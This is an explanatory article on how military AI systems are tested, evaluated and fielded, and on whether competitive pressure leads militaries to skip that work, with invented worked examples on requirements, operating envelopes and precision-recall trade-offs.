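# Testing, safety research and operator training for military AI, and the warning against skipping them in a race to deploy

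## What counts as military AI, and how weapons are normally tested

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise require human perception or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in drone video, ranking possible targets or drafting a staff briefing. It runs both in weapons and on office computers. Armed forces have long put new equipment through a sequence of tests, reviews and training courses before anyone's life depends on it. Specialists call the testing part TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testers gather evidence about a system and judge it against stated criteria. Verification checks that the developers built the system correctly, and validation checks that it does the job the military wants it to do. There is now open dispute over how far a military may shorten this work because its rivals are fielding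 AI quickly, above all in the United States, where much of the public evidence comes from.

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The news story covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of the projects, whose software identifies targets, processes surveillance and supports tactical decisions, among other tasks. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the software in operations. Those risks depend a good deal on the kind of system.

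### Three kinds of system

It helps to sort military AI systems by what happens when the software is wrong and who can stop the error before it does harm.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that circles over an area until its camera matches something to a list of targets, and then dives on it, would qualify. If the software mistakes a farm lorry for a missile launcher, the drone attacks without anyone checking the target. The error could have been prevented only earlier, by the designers who limited where and for how long the drone may search, the testers, or the commander who decided to launch it. In an operator-supervised version, someone watches and can break off an engagement.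 This is a real safeguard when the operator has minutes to act, but a much weaker one against incoming missiles, which leave only seconds.

The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, though it may track and rank targets and steer itself towards them. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. A missile that searches for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model. The same hardware can change class depending on how a unit uses it. For example, a homing missile that locks on after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are within the seeker's view.

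Public information about the use of AI in combat is patchy. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentions reports that basic autonomy guides drones in Ukraine and that Israel has used AI for targeting in Gaza. Based on the reporting, the Israeli tools appear to be decision-support systems, which is software that proposes targets, assessments or plans that a person is supposed to judge before acting. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) explains that commanders want such tools partly because they make it faster to identify and strike a target.

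A decision-support system typically errs by making a bad proposal, such as listing a building as a target without mentioning the school next door. The analyst or commander who reviews the list can reject the proposal. In principle, this makes the system safer than an autonomous weapon, but the added safety depends entirely on the quality of the review. A reviewer with a few seconds and no second source of information provides almost no check, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny even when other evidence contradicts it.

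The line between advising and acting may also move. In June 2026 Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* described a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved that April without public disclosure. The revision envisages a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be true today even if the shift comes later. If it does come, a targeting tool would take on much of the risk of an autonomous weapon, even if no new weapon had been built.

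The remaining kind is general-purpose language models and agents. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text, and an agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and a control loop so that it can carry out a task over many steps. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. A month later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump made it policy to give national security staff broad access "without delay" to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

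When staff use a language model, the source of harm is harder to locate. The model may invent a fact in an intelligence summary, and a planner may copy the summary into a plan that a commander signs two days later. Any reader along the way could catch the error, but each may rely on the others to do so. An AI agent could also take a wrong action, such as sending a message or changing a file, before anyone has read anything. Because staff use one model for hundreds of purposes, a tester has no single task to test.

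The three kinds overlap because they describe what a system does in an organisation rather than how it was built. Bloomberg News reported that in June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the press about "an interoperable network of AI agents" for commanders, part of a set of tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. An agent in that role is also a decision-support system and needs the scrutiny appropriate to both kinds.

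### The normal order of testing

Suppose an army wants software that finds military vehicles in drone images. Traditionally, the work begins with a requirement, in which the army states which vehicles the system must find, from what height, whether at night as well as by day, and with how many false alarms. The conditions under which the system is claimed to work, including terrain, weather, jamming and tempo, form its operating envelope. Testers care about this stage because they cannot later check a requirement that nobody can measure.

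Developmental testing comes next and continues while engineers design and build the system. The contractor and the programme office (the government team that buys the system and is responsible for its cost and schedule) do most of it, in laboratories, in simulation and on instrumented ranges. They want to find faults while repairs are cheap. Armed services keep large organisations for this work. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the US Air Force created its test centre in 1951, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft mishaps. The Pentagon's developmental-test office has published separate guidance for AI, including the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, seven months later, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

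Developmental testers check whether the vehicle finder meets its specification, while operational testers check whether an ordinary unit can do its job with it in bad weather, with tired operators, and against an opposing force that hides its vehicles under nets and jams the video link. Operational testing includes red-teaming, in which people play the adversary and try to make the system fail. In the United States, each service has an operational test agency that runs these trials. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official above these agencies, sets standards and approves the test plans of the largest weapons programmes.

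People outside the programme carry out the final tests because they have no stake in its schedule and know the system less well. A programme manager succeeds by delivering on time and within budget, and a contractor by having its product accepted, so bad news late in the programme threatens both, however honest they are. They also know the system so well that they tend to use it as its designers intended, which an enemy or a young conscript will not do.

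AI adds another reason to keep testers separate from developers. A developer who knows the test images can tune the model to them, even unintentionally, and the score then reveals very little about how the model will perform on new images. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Pentagon's manual for the operational testing of AI, therefore requires an independent set of test data that shares no item with the developers' own sets and that the developers never receive. But separation also has a drawback. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article in the journal of the test profession, argues that many research methods are inadequate for Pentagon programmes because of the gap between the organisations that develop AI and the government bodies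 that test it.

After the trials, lawyers conduct a weapons review to determine whether forces can use the weapon in accordance with international law, and authorized officials decide whether to field it. For some autonomous weapons, the Pentagon also requires approval from its most senior officials. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. Under Directive 3000.09, the term also covers prototypes, so a unit that takes an experimental drone to war has fielded it.

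In-service checks are the last stage and continue for as long as the weapon is in use. Units report faults, and engineers who modify the system run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to see whether the changes broke anything. This stage is the easiest to neglect. KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in the Government Accountability Office's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

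In practice the stages overlap, and operational testers reuse data from developmental trials. The Pentagon's test office wants to go further and replace the sequence with a continuous process that starts before a programme formally exists.

### Why learned software strains this order

An engineer could write the vehicle finder by hand. One rule might mark any object warmer than its surroundings and between four and ten metres long. A tester can read that rule, see at once that it will miss a tank with a cold engine, and place test cases just inside and just outside each limit. Software like this counted as AI for decades, and to a tester it is "just software", as the Pentagon's developmental-test office puts it in the Department of Defense guidebook.

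A vehicle finder built today would almost certainly be an image classifier that has learned from examples. People label thousands of pictures as "tank", "lorry" or "no vehicle", and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until most of its answers match the labels. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and individual parameters generally have no plain meaning such as "has a turret". Because no person wrote the rule that the classifier follows, people cannot find its weak points by reading it.

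An image classifier's behaviour comes from its training data. If all the pictures of tanks came from a desert in summer, the classifier may have learned to associate tanks with sand. It could then score very well on other desert pictures but miss a tank in snow. Engineers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained and tested on. These shifts happen constantly in war because the enemy can choose where to fight and repaint its vehicles.

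A subtler difficulty is predicting performance between tests. Gunners who have measured a shell's flight at ten and twenty kilometres can use physics to work out its flight at fifteen. No comparable theory exists for learned models, whose output can change sharply with a small change of input. The Pentagon's test office acknowledges in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that testers therefore struggle to infer results between or beyond the points they measured. They also cannot test every possible input. For a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images is about 1 followed by 24,000 zeros. Nearly all of these are meaningless noise, so the figure overstates the problem, but realistic conditions multiply quickly too. Ten types of vehicle, six terrains, five kinds of weather,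 four times of day and five camera heights make 6,000 combinations, and each needs many images to produce a meaningful error rate.

Testers of learned software end up with results from a sample of cases and an argument about how far those results generalize. Engineers call this argument an assurance case when testers set it out formally as claims, evidence and the reasons the evidence supports the claims.

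Updating a model can make earlier test results unreliable. Suppose that developers add winter pictures and retrain the classifier. It now finds tanks in snow, but retraining has also changed parameters it relied on in summer, so it may have become worse at telling lorries from launchers. Developers usually cannot show which functions retraining has affected, as programmers often can after changing one hand-written rule. The operational testing manual warns that repeated training on identical data can produce different models, and it directs testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit other hardware, such as a drone's small onboard computer.

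Pentagon test officials conclude that fixed configurations for testing are "a thing of the past" and that testing has to continue after fielding. That conclusion may not apply in every case, because a military can freeze a model, test that version in full and forbid changes until the next round of testing. This may well be the right choice for a weapon, though it slows repairs and adaptation to the enemy.

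### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the best-known public rule in this field, on 21 November 2012, before most of the current technology existed. The original definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, differs from today's mainly in that it uses "human operator" where the current text has "operator". The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. In its announcement, the Department of Defense cited changes in the world and in the department, as well as its own rules for renewing directives. A department official described the new text as "a clarification, not a major change".

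Its central purpose is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, and it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Pentagon defines the failures that may lead to one broadly, including coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys, cyber-attacks and unanticipated situations. For testers, this means that if a decoy fools the vehicle finder and the weapon fires, the system has failed, even though the enemy caused the error. The 2023 text aims to reduce the risk to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and makes clear that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging. It leaves open what level is acceptable and who decides.

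The directive requires designers to build each weapon so that its commanders and operators keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the force it uses, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. The armed services must put each system through realistic developmental and operational testing, whichever purchasing route they use. The directive also covers operator training and new tests after changes. How well its definitions still fit is disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that they need an update and that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to issue a revised directive within 90 days.

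The directive does not cover much of military AI. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, mines, and systems that are not weapons. It applies to a function that points out possible targets to the crew of an armed drone, because that function is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, but probably not to a program that does much the same for analysts at a headquarters. Language models on staff computers are even more clearly outside the directive. The operational testing manual does not yet cover them either, because the Pentagon has excluded generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) until it has mature procedures for testing such models.

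## The argument that a race leads militaries to skip safety work, and the case for speed

Every stage of testing takes time, and a government that expects its rival to field a better weapon soon may be unwilling to wait. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, is probably the best-known author to warn about this. In *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay in Foreign Affairs, he argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to deploy unsafe AI systems, not that it would fall behind. Countries trying to win, he argued, would endanger themselves as much as their opponents. He gave the reasoning at greater length in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

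### How competition could erode testing

Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, observe that Washington and Beijing both recognize the risks of advanced AI, yet each fears that restraint would give the other an advantage. Either government could therefore build a dangerous weapon without wanting one, because it believes the other will not wait.

Programme managers are tempted to save time on testing and training. The big trials come late in a programme, when earlier delays have often used up the schedule, and they need ranges, an opposing force and crews who could be doing something else. Cutting a month from the trials has an obvious benefit, because the weapon arrives a month sooner.

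The benefit of testing is much harder to see before something goes wrong. Nobody hears about the accidents that testing prevents, and a test that finds no fault looks like wasted time. Armed forces know the accident rates of mature equipment but not of new equipment, so engineers, testers and managers are "flying in the dark", as Scharre puts it. An official who shortens the trials may therefore have no idea how much that increases the risk of an accident. Organizations can also persuade themselves that a risk is small, which is one explanation sociologists have given for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

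If both sides reason this way, both cut their testing and neither gains a lead. Both end up with less reliable weapons, and their own soldiers are among the people most at risk because they work near the weapons and depend on them. Scharre calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety. He adds that an accident in the wrong place could escalate a crisis that neither government wanted.

His best evidence is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 US service members. Government auditors found that schedule pressure had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own downwash. In April 2000 it caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had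 mattered more than finishing the tests. The case is good evidence that a military in a hurry will drop important tests. But the hurry came from a budget deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case doesn't show whether competition between states has the same effect.

Others doubt that competition makes militaries reckless. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that armed forces are often conservative about new technology, and that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more cautious about where they use it. He is writing about nuclear forces, where he expects states to take fewer risks if they are confident that they could still retaliate after a first strike. He also describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when people overestimate how well it works. This complicates his reassuring argument, because a military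 will see the least need for testing during a hype period, when it would learn the most from it.

Scharre answers the point about conservatism well by noting that a programme can be both slow and reckless. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from initial conception to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight. Armed forces are also used to accidents. Accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, and accidents overall accounted for nearly a third of deaths in service.

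The Pentagon appears to have cut testing capacity while pushing AI. War on the Rocks reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by roughly half in May 2025. It is hard to tell how much rivalry with China contributed, since a wish to shrink the bureaucracy could also explain the cut. There is even less evidence about China. Scharre quotes the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, which predicted that Russia and China would probably field systems after less rigorous testing than American ones. Such a prediction may make the problem worse, because officials who believe it have a reason to test less themselves.

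### Whether there is an arms race

Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race in the strict sense, and his warning does not depend on one. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more countries to increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7% of its budget. Doubling that within a year would have raised total Pentagon spending by less than 1%.

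He still held this view in October 2025, when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that the rivalry was "clearly not an arms race" and preferred to call it an adoption competition. Using an estimate that was a couple of years old, he put AI at about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He estimated that the US military is at least five years behind the commercial frontier in using AI, so a lead of some months by American laboratories over Chinese ones means very little. He thought the important question was which military would first learn to use the technology well.

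The spending figures are becoming dated. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, puts the Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $1 trillion, more than 13% above the year before. That growth exceeds Wallace's threshold, but it does not by itself amount to an AI arms race, because it covers one year in one country and includes all military spending.

Officials who believe they are in a race will hurry whether or not the budget figures meet a scholar's definition of one. In 2021, Scharre advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race" because rivals may take it as a reason to cut corners themselves. The Pentagon used that phrase in its January 2026 AI strategy.

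Scharre has since moved closer to the advocates of speed. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published in March, he wrote that the strategy "rightly focuses on speed" and that the work of assuring AI systems would need to catch up. Three months later, in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), he welcomed a new Pentagon board that can waive internal rules. He still put "AI race" in quotation marks, warned that speed alone would not be enough, and asked for user training and for testing processes developed with industry. He had once written that falling behind was not the real danger, but he now expects more adaptable competitors to eclipse the United States if the Pentagon fails to change. He seems to regard both slowness and untested AI as serious dangers.

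### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a similar worry using game theory in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, though they suggest it also fits other technology races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better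 than a disaster.

A team can gain more by neglecting safety when the spread of capability, *μ*, is small, because the teams are then so close that a slightly more careless one can overtake the rest. With a large *μ*, skill and resources usually determine the winner.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the difference between the two outcomes is *e* and it arises only if the AI works. The expected gain is therefore *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two amounts are equal,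 which gives

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Five teams settle on 0.2, and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. If hostility is halved, so that *e* is 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five teams choose a safety level of 0.4. Doubling *μ* instead has the same effect.

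More surprisingly, the risk of disaster rises when every team knows the others' capabilities. With *μ* and *e* still at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk in that case at 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A leading team that knows a competitor is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This result need not count against Scharre's proposal that states be more open about testing, because he wants them to reveal how they test, which they can do without telling a rival how capable their weapons are.

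The model fits militaries poorly in several respects. Its race has one finish line and one winner, but an army that is second to field an autonomous drone still has the drone. In the model, a disaster harms every team equally, whereas a faulty weapon usually does most harm to the side using it and to nearby civilians, and may even benefit the enemy. Both differences should make a military more careful than the teams in the model. The model also assumes that precautions only reduce performance. This is partly wrong for weapons, because a tester who discovers that jamming blinds a drone helps the engineers build a better one.

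Another difference works in the opposite direction. The teams know exactly how much risk they accept, but a military that skips its trials does not, so it may cut more precautions than it would if it knew. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving all teams the same enmity and having them go straight to the equilibrium rather than react to one another over time. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for weapons. But militaries, like the teams, may cut more precautions as their rivals become more numerous, more hostile and more evenly matched.

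### The case for speed

The Pentagon agrees that there is a race but argues for moving faster. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Hegseth told his senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers normally use "alignment" to mean how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define it, so it is unclear whether he was accepting the risk of a badly written staff summary or of a wrongly chosen target.

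Hegseth argues that commercial models improve so fast that a force using one several months old is giving up an advantage, so the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release. He also expects the military to learn mainly by using AI. He wants operators to get it early, report back within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. If that is right, a long period of testing before fielding delays the most useful evidence. Hegseth also wants officials to weigh risks as though the country were already at war.

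He also includes testing in a list of "blockers" that he wants to eliminate. He probably counts testing itself as an obstacle, because the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". But the sentence is loosely written, and a generous reader could take it to mean removing obstacles to testing.

Senior officials and suppliers have made similar complaints. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has stressed that the Pentagon historically under-deployed AI. The Brennan Center quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, who says the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. Palantir sells the Pentagon its main AI targeting and intelligence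 platform, so Sankar has a commercial interest in faster adoption. Researchers without such an interest also see a reason to hurry, and CNAS (2026) calls the urgency of recent US policy appropriate.

The best argument for speed is that delay kills people too. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon took years to invest properly in armoured vehicles that could counter roadside bombs. Once Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, made them a priority in 2007, the military fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. Soldiers who died in lighter vehicles before then died partly because of the delay, but an accident report would not list it as a cause. During the 39-day war with Iran in early 2026, Iran launched more than 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region. In Foreign Affairs, Scharre compares the $4 million Patriot missile with the Shahed drones it shoots down, which cost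 about $35,000 each, and notes that the war used up roughly half of the US Patriot stock. Merops, an AI-powered interceptor, costs around $15,000. While such interceptors are still being tested, the units that need them must use scarce missiles or go without protection.

Ukraine shows what a military can gain by adapting quickly. It produces four million drones a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000. When Russian jamming began to cut the link between pilots and drones, crews could still hit targets by using software that steers the drone by itself over the last few hundred metres. A drone that had spent two years in trials against older jammers might have worked reliably in those trials and still failed against the new ones. But Ukraine's experience does not apply to every weapon. When a small drone misses, little is lost and the crew can try another version the next day, whereas a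 faulty air-defence battery may destroy a friendly aircraft the first time it goes wrong.

It is also uncertain how much time the Pentagon would save by testing less. In CNAS's March article, Scharre calls it a fallacy that policies or ethical concerns are holding back adoption, and blames bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists testing requirements as one of eight bottlenecks for autonomous drones, alongside industrial and political obstacles. If most of the delay comes from the other seven, cutting tests would add a good deal of risk and save only a modest amount of time.

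Abou-Elias and Hartung argue in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Pentagon judges success by how fast it adopts a technology rather than by reliability. This criticism is largely fair, since Hegseth ordered metrics for the speed of deployment. But he also asked for metrics of "mission impact", which could include reliability if officials design them well. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall the 1991 Gulf War, when the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors later found that coalition aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for every target destroyed.

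### When testing is worth the delay

An invented example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that a new weapon has a 10% chance of a serious failure if the military fields it now, and a 2% chance if the military tests it first. A serious failure does 100 units of harm, which might stand for lives, money or lost trust. Each month that soldiers go without the weapon does 1.5 units of harm. Testing then prevents an expected 8 units of harm (8% of 100), so it is worth the wait if it takes less than 8 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3 months.

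The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Assumption changed | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 months |
| Each month of delay costs 6 units, as it might in heavy fighting | 1.3 months |
| A failure costs 1,000 units, as it might if it widened a war | 53 months |
| Testing only lowers the chance of failure to 8% | 1.3 months |

Both sides can therefore be right about different weapons. A trench drone during a war belongs near the second row, and missile-warning software near the third, but Hegseth's sentence applies the same answer to all of them. The last row is a problem for supporters of testing, because a poor test can take as long as a good one and achieve very little.

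The example also shows how a military may test too little without meaning to. If officials believe the untested weapon has only a 4% chance of failure, they will expect testing to save 2 units and will stop after about six weeks. A programme manager who has to answer for the delay, but not for an accident three years later, will want to stop even sooner.

In practice, unlike in the example, a failure can itself cause delay. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and after the second incident the military effectively stopped using it for the rest of the invasion. Scharre considers the resulting loss of trust in the system more damaging than the incidents themselves. A military also has options between five months of testing and none. A few weeks may expose the worst faults, and a unit can sometimes use a weapon in a restricted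 way while the remaining tests continue.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For any such calculation, someone must decide how bad a failure would be and how often it is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over this decision and use talk of an arms race to justify lower standards than engineers have long applied to dangerous systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

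Khlaaf and Myers West compare the present with the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods for analysing the risks of nuclear technology while the United States was in a real arms race with the Soviet Union. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate the risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that competition with China is no excuse for abandoning such limits. They argue that lower standards may even help China, because an adversary can exploit weaknesses in poorly tested systems.

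Their history also counts against the most pessimistic version of Scharre's warning. Engineers built up the discipline of risk analysis during a nuclear arms race, so rivalry does not have to destroy it.

The Pentagon and the companies do not seem to have published a reply to Khlaaf and Myers West. A defender of speed could point out that Starr's limit was meant for a public living with nuclear power, whereas a soldier under drone attack already faces a much greater danger and may reasonably prefer an imperfect defence to none. The defender could also note that a member of the president's cabinet, not a company, signed the January strategy. These points are fair but incomplete. The soldier's preference does not account for civilians near a target, who bear some of the risk of a mistake and get none of the protection. Hegseth also declared one set of risks greater than the other without stating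 how often any system may fail.

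## Setting the requirement: what the system must do, where, and how often it may fail

Suppose an army wants a drone that searches for mobile missile launchers and shows each one it finds to an operator, who decides whether the drone should attack. In the first draft of the requirement, the drone must "reliably identify enemy launchers in relevant conditions". In trials, the drone misses half the launchers in fog. The contractor replies that fog was not a relevant condition, or that half is reliable enough for such a hard task. Because the requirement doesn't define "reliably" or "relevant conditions", no test result can prove that the drone fails to meet it.

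Pentagon test officials regard this as a particular problem for autonomous systems. The Department of Defense guidebook on such systems gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. Engineers who lack experience with autonomy may write rules so detailed that they conflict, such as forbidding the arm to touch objects while requiring it to grasp the tool. Or they may drop the arm's behaviour from the requirement as untestable and leave only a broad goal. The officials advise that a requirement should describe what the system must achieve rather than how, say which decisions the machine will make, and ask for the minimum capability the mission needs. They also want people with testing expertise to help write it.

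The companion Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems adds that a requirement should not specify AI, because AI is a design choice. The army needs to find launchers, and a contractor who can find them with radar and hand-written rules has met the need with software that is much easier to test.

### The operating envelope

An aircraft's operating envelope may be little more than a range of heights and speeds and a list of permitted weather. The launcher drone needs a longer description. The army might name three types of launcher, parked or moving, with or without camouflage nets. It might specify farmland, woodland edges and towns, by day and night, in rain but not fog, from heights of 500 to 1,500 metres, with up to ten minutes of jamming. It should also state what the drone must do when conditions fall outside these limits, such as stop searching and alert the operator.

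Some of the most important conditions are ones nobody would think to tell a human crew. An experienced observer ignores a burnt-out launcher, or one on display outside a museum. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems points out that officers who plan operations usually leave such assumptions unstated because other people can infer them. But the drone's designers and testers need them in writing.

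A drone that works only in clear weather may be useless for half the year, and an enemy that learns of the limit will move its launchers in fog. The army will still be tempted to specify a narrow range of operating conditions, because a narrow range is cheaper to test.

An envelope is also a weaker guarantee for learned software than for an aircraft. According to the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems, a learned model can fail at scattered points well inside the envelope as well as near its edges, and testers usually have no theory for predicting where. (Agents built on language models are even harder to describe this way, because nobody can list all their tasks in advance.) The department's operational testing manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), therefore requires testers to define the whole space in which the system will operate and explain why their evidence supports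 a judgement about all of it, not only the points they tested.

### Choosing what to measure

The drone can miss a launcher, mistake a lorry for one, take so long that the launcher drives away, or continue an attack after the operator calls it off. Each failure needs its own measure, with a number and a condition. For example, the drone must flag 90% of the launchers that stay in view for ten seconds, and it must break off within two seconds of an abort command, even over a weak radio link. The measures in the Department of Defense manual include response time, how often a system performs tasks nobody intended, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

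The most familiar measure, accuracy, is the share of all answers that are correct. It can be misleading when targets are rare. Suppose the drone's camera passes over 10,000 vehicles, of which 200 (2%) are launchers. The software finds 90% of the launchers, so it flags 180 and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 vehicles, which adds 490 false alarms. Its accuracy is about 95%, but only 180 of the 670 flags the operator receives (27%) are right.

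The accuracy is still 94.9%, because the software correctly ignores 9,310 ordinary vehicles. Software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate and find no launchers. These figures are invented, and real targeting software may do better or worse, but the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

Testers get a clearer picture from two other measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds, here 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 27%. Precision depends on how common the targets are as well as on the software, so the same drone can look excellent in one test and poor in another:

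| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20 (0.2%) | 18 | 499 | 3% |

A developer who tests on pictures in which half show launchers can correctly report 95% precision, but most flags will be wrong in the field if launchers make up only 2% of vehicles. If the army wants 90% precision there, the software may raise only 20 false alarms among the 9,800 other vehicles in every 10,000, so its false-alarm rate must fall from 5% to about 0.2%. The requirement should therefore state the expected mix of vehicles, or set separate limits for missed launchers and false alarms.

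Engineers sometimes combine precision and recall in a single number called the F1 score, which gives them equal weight. The launcher software scores 0.41. So would software with 90% precision and 27% recall, which would rarely raise a false alarm but would miss nearly three-quarters of the launchers. An army might accept one and reject the other. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises testers to ask a system's future users how they would trade one kind of error for the other. Testers should then check that developers use the same priorities when they train the model. Otherwise, developers may spend months improving a score that matters little to the users.

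Even well-chosen technical measures may not predict success in a mission. CNAS recommends that programme offices keep revising these measures with testers and operators as the system's design and planned use change. This makes sense during development, but a programme in trouble could also revise its measures to drop one that its system is about to fail. The army can prevent this by fixing the measures and pass marks before each formal trial, and by recording who approved any later change and why.

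### Comparing the drone with people

The army cannot judge whether finding 90% of launchers is good enough without knowing what share its soldiers find now. If trained analysts find 70% in the same video, the drone could be a large improvement, but if they find 97%, it could produce worse results.

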